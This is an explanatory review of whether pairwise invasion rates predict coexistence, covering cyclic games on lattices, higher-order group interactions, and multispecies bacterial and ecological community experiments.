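Some evidence suggests that corrected equations remain useful when selection is stronger. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) found that their weak-selection equations for games with punishment reproduced the main features of earlier simulations with stronger selection. But they also cite a result that evolution in structured populations has, in general, no simple exact formula unless P = NP, a claim about efficient computation that most experts doubt.

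Loops are a hard test for the correction because their effects are often indirect. Suppose that A beats B at rate k_A, B beats C at rate k_B, and C beats A at rate k_C. In a well-mixed population, the share of A grows at the rate k_A × B − k_C × C, where the letters stand for shares. Setting this and the other two growth rates to zero gives the balanced shares:

A : B : C = k_B : k_C : k_A

The rate k_A at which A beats B therefore determines the share of C, which beats A. If all three rates are 1, each strategy has a third of the population. If k_A falls to 0.2, the shares become 45% A, 45% B and 9% C. A takes less from B, the extra Bs take more from C, and fewer Cs remain to replace A. The same survival of the weakest appeared in loops with unequal invasion rates on a lattice.

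This loop is a zero-sum game, so under weak selection a regular graph should change only how fast it runs. Simulations of rock-paper-scissors show larger effects. In *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks*, Szolnoki and Szabó (2004) gave individuals on lattices some permanent links to distant sites and some partners chosen anew each time. They found three kinds of long-run state on every network they tried.

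Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, describe a more extreme case, in which the weakest strategy takes over completely. A cooperator pays a cost r to give its partner a benefit of 1, and a defector gives nothing. The third strategy, T, is a variant of tit-for-tat. T players give nothing to defectors, θ_C times the usual donation to cooperators, and θ_T times the usual donation to one another. They pay in proportion to what they give. With r = 0.1, θ_C = 1.5 and θ_T = 0.1, the invasion rates are:

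| Game 13: invasion rate of | into cooperators | into defectors | into T |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperators | 0 | −0.1 | 1.31 |
| defectors | 0.1 | 0 | −0.09 |
| T | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Defectors beat cooperators, and cooperators easily beat T. T has only a slight advantage over defectors, and none until T players meet one another.

The simulations placed equal numbers of the three strategies at random on a 600 × 600 lattice, where each of the 360,000 players had four neighbours. Players used the Fermi rule with β = 10, so they had a 73% chance of copying a neighbour who earned 0.1 more and almost always copied one who earned 1 more.

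T took over in two stages. First, cooperators quickly replaced T players wherever they met, and defectors replaced the cooperators. With so few T players left to exploit, the cooperators died out. A few clusters of T players survived without meeting any cooperators, partly because T had only a weak advantage over defectors, so the clusters grew slowly. In the second stage, these clusters spread until they had replaced all the defectors.

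When Wang and colleagues raised θ_T to 1, T players earned more from one another and did better against both rivals, yet T no longer took over. All three strategies persisted, replacing one another in waves that moved across the lattice.

### Does the lattice cause the takeover?

Wang and colleagues found only cycles, and no stable equilibrium, in an infinite, well-mixed population for either value of θ_T. They concluded that the takeover by T happens only in structured populations. But their comparison changes population size as well as structure. If their well-mixed equations start from equal shares with θ_T = 0.1, the share of cooperators falls to far less than one in 360,000, while the share of T players never falls much below half a percent. A finite, well-mixed population of the same size as the structured one would therefore lose its cooperators, and T would probably then take over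 there too.

The coexistence at θ_T = 1 is stronger evidence that the lattice matters. The well-mixed equations again predict that cooperators become too rare to survive in a population of 360,000, but they persisted on the lattice. Different regions can be at different stages of the cycle, so cooperators that die out in one region can return from another.

The corrected matrix does not predict this coexistence. With four neighbours and the birth-death correction, the product of the winning rates is 0.018 at θ_T = 0.1 and 0.070 at θ_T = 1. The product of the losing rates is larger in both cases, at 0.020 and 0.088, so the cycles should keep widening in both. On the lattice, however, one case ended in a takeover and the other in lasting coexistence.

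### Coexistence in uneven environments

Spatial structure can also make predictions from invasion rates fail without strong selection or chance. Freire and colleagues showed this with a model in which invasion rates vary from place to place. They defined each strategy's overall invasion rate as its growth rate across the whole area when it is rare everywhere.

In one of their examples, position runs from 0 to 1. Strategy 1 invades strategy 2 at rate −0.3 everywhere, and strategy 2 invades strategy 1 at rate 0.5 − 2 × position. With a movement rate of 0.01, the overall invasion rates are about −0.30 and 0.15, so strategy 2 should exclude strategy 1. It did when strategy 1 started with a 20% share everywhere, but when strategy 1 started with 50%, the two settled at a stable mixture.

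Strategy 2 wins outright only in the first quarter of the area. Everywhere else, both local invasion rates are negative, so the pair is bistable. Strategy 1 starts with a 50% share, which is above its local threshold at all positions beyond 0.4, so it takes over there while strategy 2 takes over the other end.

Freire and colleagues call the underlying pattern a backward bifurcation. As conditions for strategy 1 worsen, it loses the ability to invade before it loses the ability to persist. Between those two points, it survives if already established but cannot return once lost. When movement has no preferred direction, their formula implies that this range exists if strategy 2's overall invasion rate is positive but the average of its local rates is negative. In the example, that average is −0.5.

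This kind of coexistence requires at least one of the local rates to change sign across the area. If strategy 1's rate is positive everywhere and strategy 2's is negative everywhere, the usual exclusion follows. Faster movement can also prevent coexistence. In a closely related example, the stable mixture disappeared when the movement rate rose from 0.01 to 0.04, because strategy 2's overall rate had become negative too.

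Spatial structure can also change how a pair of coexisting strategies resists a third. Freire and colleagues found that some stable spatial mixtures, unlike stable mixtures in a well-mixed population, had a negative average resistance, meaning that the two residents together made it easier for a third strategy to enter.

Another example comes from a standard model of infection with two strains. The strains' overall invasion rates were about −0.004 and 0.0005, but simulations still reached a stable mixture from some starting points. The effect therefore does not require freely chosen rates, although nobody has shown that it occurs in a real infection.

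### What would settle the disagreement?

The corrected matrix is most reliable when selection is weak, the environment is uniform and the population is large enough that chance rarely removes a strategy. Selection in Game 13 is not weak, and even if it were, Cox and Durrett's proofs would not cover the game because its square lattice has only two dimensions. Pairwise information is still enough to make the prediction in the uneven environments, but the analyst needs a map of the local rates, the speed of movement and the starting shares, not just the signs of two overall rates.

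A useful experiment for Game 13 would keep θ_T at 1 and gradually weaken selection, on a lattice large enough that no strategy dies out by chance. The corrected matrix predicts cycles that keep widening. If these cycles replace coexistence as selection weakens, strong selection caused the mismatch. If all three strategies persist even under very weak selection, the corrected matrix omits some effect of the lattice.

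Running the same game on a random network where each individual has four neighbours, as on the lattice, would test whether waves sustain coexistence. The random network has no separate regions for waves to cross, so coexistence on the lattice but not on the network would suggest that the waves are responsible. A well-mixed population of the same size should be the third comparison, because Wang and colleagues' infinite population cannot show what happens after cooperators die out.

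## Are pairs enough when individuals interact in groups?

The corrections for spatial structure all start from payoffs between two individuals. When a prediction from such payoffs fails, the analyst may know too little about the pairs. In Games 4 and 5, predictions based only on which strategy wins each pairing got the survivors wrong, but predictions that used the sizes of the invasion rates got them right. Alternatively, three strategies together may have effects that no experiment with two of them can show, in which case measuring the pairs more carefully would not help. Researchers disagree about which explanation accounts for most failures.

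### Why group payoffs are nonlinear

When individuals interact in random pairs, each meets a j-player with probability xⱼ, the share of j-players, so its average payoff is a weighted sum of the shares. In a group of three, the other two members are one j-player and one k-player with probability 2xⱼxₖ. Average payoffs can then contain products of shares, with up to d − 1 factors in groups of d players.

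Payoffs in groups are nonlinear in the strategies' shares when a co-player's effect depends on who else is in the group. In the joint projects of Otsubo and colleagues, for instance, an extra contribution helps only if it lifts the group over a threshold. Group size alone does not make payoffs nonlinear. If individuals earn the sum of what they would earn from each co-player separately, the products of shares cancel and payoffs stay linear. Payoffs are also linear in a simple public goods game, where each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's payoff.

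Invasion rates can then mislead even with two strategies. Suppose that, in groups of three, strategy 1 earns 1 more than strategy 2 if neither co-player uses strategy 1, 2 less if one does, and 1 more if both do. At a share of x, its average advantage is

(1 − x)² − 4x(1 − x) + x² = 1 − 6x + 6x²

Strategy 1 invades strategy 2 at rate 1, and strategy 2 invades strategy 1 at rate −1. In a two-player game, strategy 1 would therefore exclude strategy 2. In this group game, strategy 1 has a negative advantage when its share is between 21% and 79%, so a few users of strategy 1 spread to 21% of the population and stop. The two invasion rates do not show this, but an analyst who watched the two strategies compete for long enough would see it.

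Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, proved that a game with d players and n strategies can have as many as

(d − 1)ⁿ⁻¹

isolated equilibria with all strategies present. For two players this is 1, however many strategies there are. For four players and three strategies it is 9. When Gokhale and Traulsen drew the payoffs of such games at random, about 24% had two or more of these equilibria. Not all of them are stable, and games with the maximum number became rarer as the researchers added players or strategies. But where several stable mixtures exist, the starting shares decide which one the population reaches. The analyst also loses a shortcut, because the rule that long-run average shares match the equilibrium depends on linear payoffs.

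### A bonus that pair contests cannot reveal

Game 8, the loop of three strategies, shows how a group effect can escape every test of pairs. With a = 2 and b = 1, the losing rates outweigh the winning ones and the cycles keep widening. Now suppose that individuals interact in random groups of three. Each earns its average payoff from Game 8 against the two co-players, plus a bonus g if the group contains all three strategies. The payoff of strategy 1 becomes

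f₁ = −2x₂ + x₃ + 2gx₂x₃

and the other two payoffs follow the same pattern. When only two strategies are present, nobody ever receives the bonus. Every pair contest therefore runs exactly as before, from any starting shares. This makes the bonus harder to detect than Kuperman's mate-finding term, which would show up in a contest between two strategies at intermediate shares.

At equal shares, all three strategies still earn the same. To test stability, let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be small deviations from 1/3, which must add up to zero. The bonus term for strategy 1 changes by (2g/3)(d₂ + d₃), which equals −(2g/3)d₁, so a strategy that becomes too common receives the bonus less often. The population's average payoff does not change to first order. The deviation d₁ therefore changes at the rate

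(1/3)[−2d₂ + d₃ − (2g/3)d₁]

Let D = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² measure the total deviation. Multiplying each deviation by its rate of change, adding the three results and doubling the sum gives

dD/dt = (2/3)[−(d₁d₂ + d₂d₃ + d₃d₁) − (2g/3)D]

Because the deviations add up to zero, the sum of products in the round brackets equals −D/2. Hence

dD/dt = (3 − 4g)D/9

Small deviations shrink if g is above 0.75 and grow if it is below. For other values of a and b, the threshold is 3(a − b)/4.

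The bonus stabilises only populations that are already fairly mixed. With g = 1, a numerical solution that starts at shares of 60%, 20% and 20% spirals in to equal shares, but one that starts at 80%, 10% and 10% spirals outwards. When nearly everyone uses one strategy, almost no group contains all three. One of the rare strategies then grows at rate 1 and the other shrinks at rate 2, as they would without the bonus, so no bonus, however large, makes the game permanent. For this loop, pairwise rates can rule out permanence but cannot determine whether a stable mixture exists.

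Griffin and Wu (2023), in *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle*, found the same pattern in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs from both pairs and groups of three. In one of their examples, a rock player that met two scissors players earned twice its usual win. Populations inside an unstable cycle approached equal shares, while those outside it moved towards the edge. Three-strategy games between pairs have no isolated cycles. When Griffin and Wu raised the winning payoffs further, the cycle disappeared and every simulated population approached equal shares. But their groups also alter contests between two strategies, so tests of pairs could reveal part of the effect.

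### How bystanders reverse an invasion

On a lattice, a third strategy can affect a contest between two others by being next to them. Szolnoki, Vukov and Perc (2014), in *From pairwise to group interactions in games of cyclic dominance*, simulated a loop in which strategy 1 beats 0, 0 beats 2 and 2 beats 1. The winner of each pairing earned that pair's invasion rate, and the loser lost the same amount. A player with a higher payoff than its neighbour could take over the neighbour's site. In one version, each contestant's payoff came only from its pairing with the other. In the other versions, it was the sum of the contestant's payoffs from its four or eight nearest neighbours.

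To isolate the effect of the third strategy, the researchers placed blocks of it along the border between the other two. Players in these blocks could neither spread nor change strategy. The invasion rates were 0.98 for strategy 1 against 0, 0.25 for 0 against 2, and 1 for 2 against 1. When contestants counted only each other, the blocks made no difference. With four neighbours, the blocks slowed the advance of strategy 1 into 0. In the other contest tested, they made strategy 0 lose ground to strategy 2, which it normally beats.

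A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each contestant has one neighbour from a block, and that its remaining neighbours use its own strategy and so add nothing to its payoff:

| Contest | Payoffs without the third strategy | Payoffs with one such neighbour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 0.98 and −0.98 | −0.02 and −0.73 |
| 0 against 2 | 0.25 and −0.25 | −0.73 and 0.75 |

Strategy 0 loses heavily to a neighbour playing strategy 1, while strategy 2 gains from such a neighbour. These effects are much larger than strategy 0's small advantage over strategy 2.

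The larger neighbourhoods also changed which strategy was most common. When contestants counted only each other, strategy 2 led if strategy 1 beat strategy 0 at a high enough rate. With four or eight neighbours, strategy 2 never led, and strategy 1 led if strategy 0 beat strategy 2 at a high enough rate.

These results weaken the case for predicting outcomes from who wins each pair more than the case for predicting them from pairwise payoffs. Each player adds up payoffs from separate pairs, which would keep payoffs linear in a well-mixed population. Someone who knew those payoffs and the neighbourhood size could predict the reversal, as in the table.

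### Signs that rule out stable coexistence

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, some combinations of helpful and harmful effects between species make stable coexistence impossible, however strong or weak the effects are. Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026) studied these combinations in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*. They specified only whether each species grows or dies out alone and whether it helps or harms each of the others, and assumed that every species limits its own growth. They then asked whether any growth rates and effect sizes that fit this description could give a stable equilibrium with all the species present.

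The simplest impossible pattern is obligate mutualism, in which every species dies out alone but benefits from all the others. Suppose that two such species have equal densities y and each grows at the per-head rate

−1 − y + my

where m measures the benefit from the partner. If m exceeds 1, an equilibrium exists at y = 1/(m − 1). But slightly above that density both species keep growing, and slightly below it both decline. Çelik and colleagues proved that obligate mutualism is impossible for any number of species. They also proved that all eleven four-species patterns that an earlier computer search had flagged as impossible really are.

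The result also holds for the equivalent games, where the signs come from comparing each strategy's payoffs with those of the extra strategy that represents empty space. In one five-strategy game, the only equilibrium with every strategy present has them in equal shares, and the signs alone show that it cannot be stable.

Higher-order terms can remove the obstacle. Çelik and colleagues give an example with four mutualists, in which species i grows at the per-head rate

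−1 − yᵢ + 2 × (sum of the other densities) − (2/3) × (sum of yⱼyₖ over all six pairs)

If all densities equal y, this is −1 + 5y − 4y². It is zero at y = 1/4 and y = 1, and positive in between. All four species can therefore persist at a stable equilibrium where each has a density of 1, but they all die out if they start at equal densities below 1/4. Any two of them would die out without the other two.

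Çelik and colleagues then proved that, for any growth rates and pairwise effects, adding suitable terms with products of two and three densities creates a stable equilibrium. A forbidden sign pattern therefore rules out stable coexistence only if the analyst can also rule out such terms. The theorem does not show that these terms are likely, because Çelik and colleagues chose them to cancel the pairwise effects near the equilibrium.

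*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) reviews models with randomly drawn higher-order terms. In some, these terms help species coexist, while in others, more variable terms cause more extinctions. Part of the difference comes from how the models measure abundance. If abundances must add up to one, each species' share falls as the number of species grows, and products of several shares become very small. In diverse communities, higher-order terms therefore matter less in these models than in models where total abundance can grow.

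### A parasitic fly that turns a hierarchy into a loop

Field data from Puerto Rico suggest how a third party could prevent exclusion. *Higher-Order Interactions Can Promote Coexistence by Rewiring Intransitivities Into Competitive Networks* (Hajian-Forooshani, Perfecto and colleagues, 2026) reports monthly surveys of ants on 118 citrus trees over two years. The researchers put five tuna baits on each tree, checked them after 5–10 minutes and again after 45–60 minutes, and recorded how often one kind of ant had replaced another. The results formed a strict hierarchy with the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* at the top. It should have excluded the others, but several species persisted and ants took territory from one another.

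Parasitic flies attack the fire ants and make them forage less. The flies typically take more than an hour to arrive, so the bait checks would have missed much of their effect. Hajian-Forooshani and colleagues modelled this effect by multiplying the fire ant's chance of being displaced by a factor between 1 and 27, and dividing its chance of displacing others by the same factor.

When the flies' effect was of intermediate strength, the pair outcomes formed loops. In one, fire ants beat *Wasmannia* ants, *Wasmannia* beat *Monomorium*, and *Monomorium* beat fire ants. These three coexisted in lattice simulations over part of the range. Fire ants took over if the flies' effect was weak, and *Wasmannia* did if it was very strong. A loop did not guarantee that all its members survived. Just after the first pair outcome reversed, only fire ants and *Monomorium* persisted.

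The researchers did not measure how strongly the flies affect the trees, so the study shows only that flies could explain the diversity. It also leaves a role for pairwise tests. If the number of flies were constant, an analyst could rerun the bait experiments for long enough to include the flies and use the new results. But fly numbers fluctuate, so a single table of pair outcomes may soon be out of date.

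### Indirect effects are not group interactions

Defenders of pairwise models reply that many apparent group effects are chains of ordinary pairwise ones. Pérez-Reche describes how ecologists distinguish these interaction chains from higher-order interactions. In an interaction chain, one species affects another by changing the density of a third. In a higher-order interaction, the effect each individual of one species has on another depends on the density of a third. *Connecting higher-order interactions with ecological stability in experimental aquatic food webs* uses the same distinction.

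Strategy 2 survives in Game 5 because of such a chain, which the pairwise matrix already contains. So if a strategy that loses in pairs survives, that alone is not evidence of group interactions. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* uses simulations to test whether such indirect effects are enough to explain emergent coexistence.

An unmeasured resource can also look like a group interaction. Suppose that several species consume one resource, which enters the habitat at rate s and decays at rate δ. Let C be the sum of the species' densities, each multiplied by its consumption rate. If the resource level adjusts quickly, it settles at

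s/(δ + C) = (s/δ)(1 − C/δ + C²/δ² − …)

where the series holds if C is smaller than δ. The squared term contains products of two species' densities, so a model that lists only the consumers needs higher-order terms. A model that includes the resource needs only pairwise effects between each consumer and the resource. Pérez-Reche concludes that the order of an interaction depends partly on which variables the model includes. For an analyst, measuring the resource may be easier than testing every trio.

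### Which experiment separates the two?

Observing a whole community is often not enough to tell whether its species interact only in pairs. In *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight*, Calleja-Solanas, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2026) simulated three species with known higher-order interactions and fitted a purely pairwise model to the results. In one case, the fitted model reproduced each species' changes in density with a correlation of about 0.99 but wrongly represented one species as a predator of another. In a second case with slightly different coefficients, the pairwise model failed badly and predicted that two species would die out, even though the higher-order terms had about the same relative weight as in the first.

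Another common test is to fit a model to pairs and check its predictions against a larger community. A wrong prediction suggests a higher-order interaction but does not prove one. *Open challenges for microbial network construction and analysis* points out that the model may be wrong for other reasons.

A better experiment changes the densities of two species separately and together, and immediately measures the growth of a third. The researcher needs four per-head growth rates for the third species: r₀ at the starting densities, r₁ with more of the first species, r₂ with more of the second, and r₁₂ with more of both. The quantity of interest is

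E = r₁₂ − r₁ − r₂ + r₀

If the two effects add up, E is zero. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues give the mathematical version of this test, which checks whether a species' growth rate responds additively to joint changes in two other species. Chains do not affect E if it is measured quickly enough, because they act only after densities have changed.

For example, suppose the third species grows at 0.9 at the starting densities, at 0.6 with more of the first species, and at 0.5 with more of the second. If the effects were additive, it would grow at 0.2 with more of both. A measured rate of 0.4 would give E = 0.2. But if each growth rate has an independent standard error of 0.05, E has a standard error of 0.1, so even this fairly large effect would be only two standard errors from zero.

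In the bonus example, the researcher would add a few users of strategy 1 to a fresh, even mixture of strategies 2 and 3. Based on the pairwise rates, strategy 1 should shrink at a rate of 0.25, but with g = 1 it grows at 0.25. The researcher has to measure the growth rate immediately, because strategy 3 is already displacing strategy 2.

A nonzero E shows that the effects do not add up, but a shared resource could be the cause. Repeating the experiment with the resource level held constant would test this. If E falls to zero, the species were affecting one another through the resource, and a pairwise model that includes the resource may be enough. If E stays the same, the analyst needs another explanation, such as a direct group interaction, and has to measure trios.

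## How often pairwise predictions fail in bacterial communities and models

Games 4 and 5 prove that predictions from pair outcomes can fail, but both were built for that purpose. Most of the evidence on how often they fail comes from bacteria and from models of ecological communities. These tests on species cannot give a failure rate for strategies in general, because that rate depends on which interactions are typical, and those of soil bacteria may be nothing like those of people who imitate one another. The experiments can show whether pair outcomes are enough to predict coexistence when no theorist has chosen the interactions.

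The models apply to games more directly than the bacterial communities do, because a model community whose species all grow equally fast in an empty habitat is equivalent to a game with one strategy per species.

### Stable communities taken apart

Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, studied 12 bacterial communities that already persisted in the laboratory. They ran hundreds of competition experiments between pairs from the same community, under the conditions in which the whole community had persisted. According to CNB-CSIC, the communities had between three and ten species, and the researchers tested every possible pair.

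Exclusion was the most common outcome. In *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026) report that up to 60–70% of pairs fail to coexist in such experiments. The assembly rule of Friedman and colleagues predicts communities like these poorly. Suppose ten species persist together, but 60% of their 45 pairs end in exclusion, so only 18 pairs coexist. The rule requires every pair of survivors to coexist, and seven survivors would need 21 coexisting pairs. It therefore predicts that at most six species survive.

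The exclusions were also strongly hierarchical, so a species rarely excluded one ranked above it. The most abundant species in a community tended to win their pair contests. The pair results therefore helped predict which species would be common, even though they predicted survival poorly.

Varied conditions in nature cannot explain this result, because the pairs and the communities grew under the same conditions. Such variation could still explain why the 20 strains that Higgins, Friedman and colleagues studied in *Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy* live together in soil, even though their pair contests also formed a strong hierarchy. When the researchers grew all 20 together in the laboratory, only three survived, as the assembly rule predicts.

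### Do the experiments contradict each other?

In the 2017 test by Friedman and colleagues, the rule predicted survival in trios with about 90% accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results of Chang and colleagues, but the two studies chose their species differently. Friedman and colleagues mixed eight soil bacteria whether or not the mixtures would last, so the rule could either predict a loss that didn't happen or miss one that did. Chang and colleagues began with species that had all survived, so their experiment could reveal only wrongly predicted losses.

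The same data could support both results. In the 2017 test, all three species survived in 13 of the 54 trios, and 90% accuracy corresponds to about 16 mistakes. If each of those 13 trios had contained one excluding pair, the rule would have wrongly predicted a loss in each, accounting for 13 of the roughly 16 mistakes. A rule can therefore be right about most species in arbitrary mixtures yet wrong about every mixture in which all the species persist. The share of excluding pairs in those 13 trios would be a useful comparison.

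The food supply may also affect how often pairwise predictions fail. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi describe the 2023 communities as competing for a single supplied resource while feeding on one another's by-products. A species grown with only one partner loses the by-products of all the others. Communities that have stabilized through such exchanges may contain many species that need several partners, whereas eight species picked by a researcher have not gone through that selection.

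Success in pairs does predict the composition of some larger mixtures. *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* reports that strains of rhizobia, bacteria that live in the roots of legumes such as peas and clover, followed the same hierarchy in pairs as in mixtures of six or eight strains.

Papers on both sides of the debate cite a 2018 experiment with human gut bacteria by Venturelli and colleagues. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi cite it as an example of a stable community in which many members fail to coexist in pairs. *Competitive interactions between culturable bacteria are highly non-additive* cites it among studies in which pairwise interactions accurately predicted larger communities. Both descriptions can be true because the predictions came from a model that includes the strength of each interaction, not just which species wins each pairing.

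### Communities with random interactions

To find out whether many excluding pairs require special mechanisms, Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi simulated communities whose interactions they drew at random. They measured each species' density u as a fraction of the density it reaches alone, and used the Lotka-Volterra equations

duᵢ/dt = uᵢ(1 − uᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼuⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other species. Aᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i, relative to the effect that species i has on itself. A rare species i grows among settled j at the rate 1 + Aᵢⱼ, so it cannot invade if Aᵢⱼ is below −1.

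All the species here grow at the same rate when rare in an empty habitat, so the equivalent game has invasion rates aᵢⱼ = 1 + Aᵢⱼ. Game 5 can serve as an example. Dividing all its rates by 4 slows the dynamics without changing the outcome, and subtracting 1 from each then gives a community of three competitors:

| Effect on | of species 1 | of species 2 | of species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| species 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
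| species 2 | −1.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| species 3 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1 |

Species 1 excludes species 2 when only the two are present, but all three species persist together, at densities of 16/27, 4/27 and 12/27. Emergent coexistence can therefore occur without a helpful species.

Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi simulated communities that started with 80 species. They drew the species' effects on one another from a normal distribution, varied its mean and spread, and ran 100 communities for each combination. Over a wide range of values, most stable communities with at least three survivors contained at least one excluding pair. This required effects that were mostly competitive and varied enough, or an average effect close to −1. The pattern also appeared when growth rates differed, when many species had no effect on one another, and in several models with other growth laws.

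Requiring only one excluding pair is a weak criterion. A community of ten species has 45 pairs, so if each pair had an independent 5% chance of being excluding, 90% of such communities would contain at least one. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi also count bistable pairs as excluding, since the two species do not coexist. When the average effect is −1, each species in a pair has a 50% chance of being unable to invade the other, so a third of the pairs they count as excluding in the starting pool are bistable.

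The share of pairs that fail to coexist is a better comparison with the bacteria. This share varied widely among the simulated communities, and its maximum fell as the number of species grew, because a large community with too much strong competition becomes unstable. In a community of ten species, up to about 60% of pairs could still fail to coexist, which is close to the experimental values. The model therefore shows that ordinary pairwise effects could produce what Chang and colleagues saw, but it does not establish that these effects were the actual cause.

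Emergent coexistence disappears if the effects are symmetric, meaning that the two species in each pair affect each other equally. In the equivalent game, aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, and the population's average payoff f̄ rises until it reaches a maximum. At an equilibrium, moving a small share ε from strategy j to strategy i changes f̄ by −2ε²aᵢⱼ. If aᵢⱼ were negative, this would increase f̄, so the equilibrium could not be a maximum. Every pair in a stable mixture must therefore be able to coexist. The opposite mistake, predicting coexistence that does not occur, is still possible, as in the symmetric Game 4.

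### When direct effects stop being a guide

In the three-species example, species 3 competes with species 2 and reduces its growth, but it also suppresses species 1, which harms species 2 much more than species 3 does. The direct effect of species 3 on species 2 is −0.25, while the indirect effect through species 1 is (−1.25) × (−0.75), or about +0.94.

Longer chains pass through some species more than once. Those of three, four, five and six steps contribute about −0.34, 1.49, −1.22 and 2.32, so the sum does not converge. Solving the equilibrium equations directly gives a net effect of 1.63. Raising the growth rate of species 3 by 0.01 would therefore increase the abundance of species 2 by about 0.016, or 11%. An experiment with only these two species would show just the harm that species 3 does to species 2.

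Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi identify communities in which chains matter this much by measuring collectivity, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix of effects between different species. If collectivity is below 1, the effects of chains become negligible as the chains get longer. If it is above 1, they do not, and net effects can be unrelated to direct effects. The example has a collectivity of about 1.4, and most of the simulated communities with emergent coexistence had a collectivity near or above 1.

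Adding species tends to increase collectivity. If every species affects every other by the same amount μ, the collectivity of n species is (n − 1)|μ|. It exceeds 1 with more than three species when μ is −0.5, and with more than 11 when μ is −0.1. This may help explain why simple rules work better for trios than for larger sets.

However, pair outcomes can still predict coexistence when collectivity is high. If ten species all affect one another by −0.9, their collectivity is 8.1, but every pair coexists and so do all ten, as the assembly rule predicts. The rule fails when strong effects are also uneven enough for some species to shelter others from competition.

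Measuring the sizes of the effects avoids the assembly rule's mistake but creates another difficulty. To predict densities, an analyst has to invert the matrix of effects, which can magnify small errors to a degree measured by the matrix's condition number. In simulations with errors of about 10%, roughly half of the sets of species predicted to coexist did so when the condition number was 5, but only about 15% did when it was 20. The three-species example has a condition number of about 10, and Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi expect the minimum for communities with emergent coexistence to grow with the number of species.

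### Coexistence in a ranked community

A complete exclusion hierarchy has been proven to leave only the top strategy, so the hierarchy that Chang and colleagues observed may seem incompatible with a community that keeps ten species.

The proof requires a complete hierarchy, in which one member of every pair excludes the other. Ecologists also call a community hierarchical, or transitive, if exclusion occurs in only some pairs and always follows the same ranking. The remaining pairs can coexist, so the proof doesn't apply to these communities.

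Miller and Max (2025), in *Multispecies Coexistence Emerges From Pairwise Exclusions in Communities With Competitive Hierarchy*, built a simple model in which species face a trade-off and their coexistence is emergent, even though their interactions are competitive, pairwise and transitive. They then showed that coexistence is typically emergent in well-known models that combine a hierarchy with a trade-off.

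One such model concerns competition and colonisation. Strong competitors take over patches of habitat from weaker ones, but weak competitors spread faster to new patches. Let species 1 be the strongest, and let pᵢ be the fraction of patches that species i holds. It colonises at rate cᵢ, and every occupied patch becomes empty at rate m. The per-head growth rate of species i is

cᵢ(1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ) − m − (c₁p₁ + … + cᵢ₋₁pᵢ₋₁)

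The first term covers patches that are empty or held by weaker species. The last covers losses to stronger ones. With m = 1 and colonisation rates of 2, 5 and 10, the outcomes are:

| Species present at the start | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 10% | – |
| 1 and 3 | 50% | – | 30% |
| 2 and 3 | – | 80% | dies out |
| all three | 50% | 10% | 15% |

Species 2 excludes species 3 when species 2 holds 80% of the patches. Species 1 reduces species 2 to 10%, which leaves enough space for species 3. The assembly rule would keep species 1 and 2 and wrongly predict that species 3 is lost.

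Such coexistence is fragile because, if species 1 disappeared, species 2 would spread and eliminate species 3. The order of arrival also matters, because species 3 cannot join species 2 until species 1 is present.

In this model, the strongest species in a lasting community must coexist with every other member when only the two are present, because a weaker species that can persist alongside all its stronger competitors can also persist alongside the strongest alone. Exclusions can therefore occur only among the other n − 1 species, so at most (n − 2)/n of all pairs can end in exclusion. That is one third for three species and 80% for ten. The trade-off could account for the high figures in large communities, but it could not explain a trio in which two pairs end in exclusion.

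The competitive ranking also doesn't determine which species will be common. *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies* proves that suitable colonisation rates can produce any set of abundances under any ranking, so the strongest competitor may be the rarest species. Even if such a trade-off was at work in the 2023 experiment, it would not by itself explain the link between abundance and winning. Miller et al. (2024) note in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off* that May and Nowak studied equations identical to the model's for infectious diseases.

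Other ranked models support the assembly rule. In *Selection Rules for Species Coexistence in a Hierarchical May-Leonard Model*, Samanta, Dawn and colleagues (2026) studied a chain in which A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks D and D attacks E. Each attack leaves a vacant site, and all five species reproduce into vacant sites. Coexistence of all five species is generally unstable. But if every species has the same ratio of mortality to reproduction, A, C and E can persist together because none of them attacks another.

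The assembly rule predicts the same three survivors, A, C and E. Nothing attacks A, which eliminates B. With B gone, C survives and eliminates D, which allows E to survive. But this coexistence depends on exactly equal ratios, and the survivors' final shares depend on their starting shares. In simulations of small populations, chance extinctions dominated.

Pairwise predictions can also fail because of the timing of growth. Laboratory bacteria often grow in cycles, with a delay after each transfer to fresh food, then rapid growth until the food runs out. *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource* models strains that differ in this delay, their growth rate and the number of cells they produce from the food. A strain that beats every other strain in pairs may lose when all the strains compete together, which cannot happen in a matrix game with a complete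 exclusion hierarchy. Strains that coexist in pairs generally do not all coexist, because every pair would need the same balance between delay and growth rate.

### Why loops are not the explanation

Rock-paper-scissors loops, once a natural candidate for explaining coexistence among species that exclude one another, were rare in the bacterial experiments that Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi review. Only 0–0.3% of trios connected by exclusions formed loops, compared with the 25% expected by chance. For 20 soil bacteria, Gore reported no loops, while Park and colleagues cite what seems to be the same experiment as having three among almost 1,000 trios.

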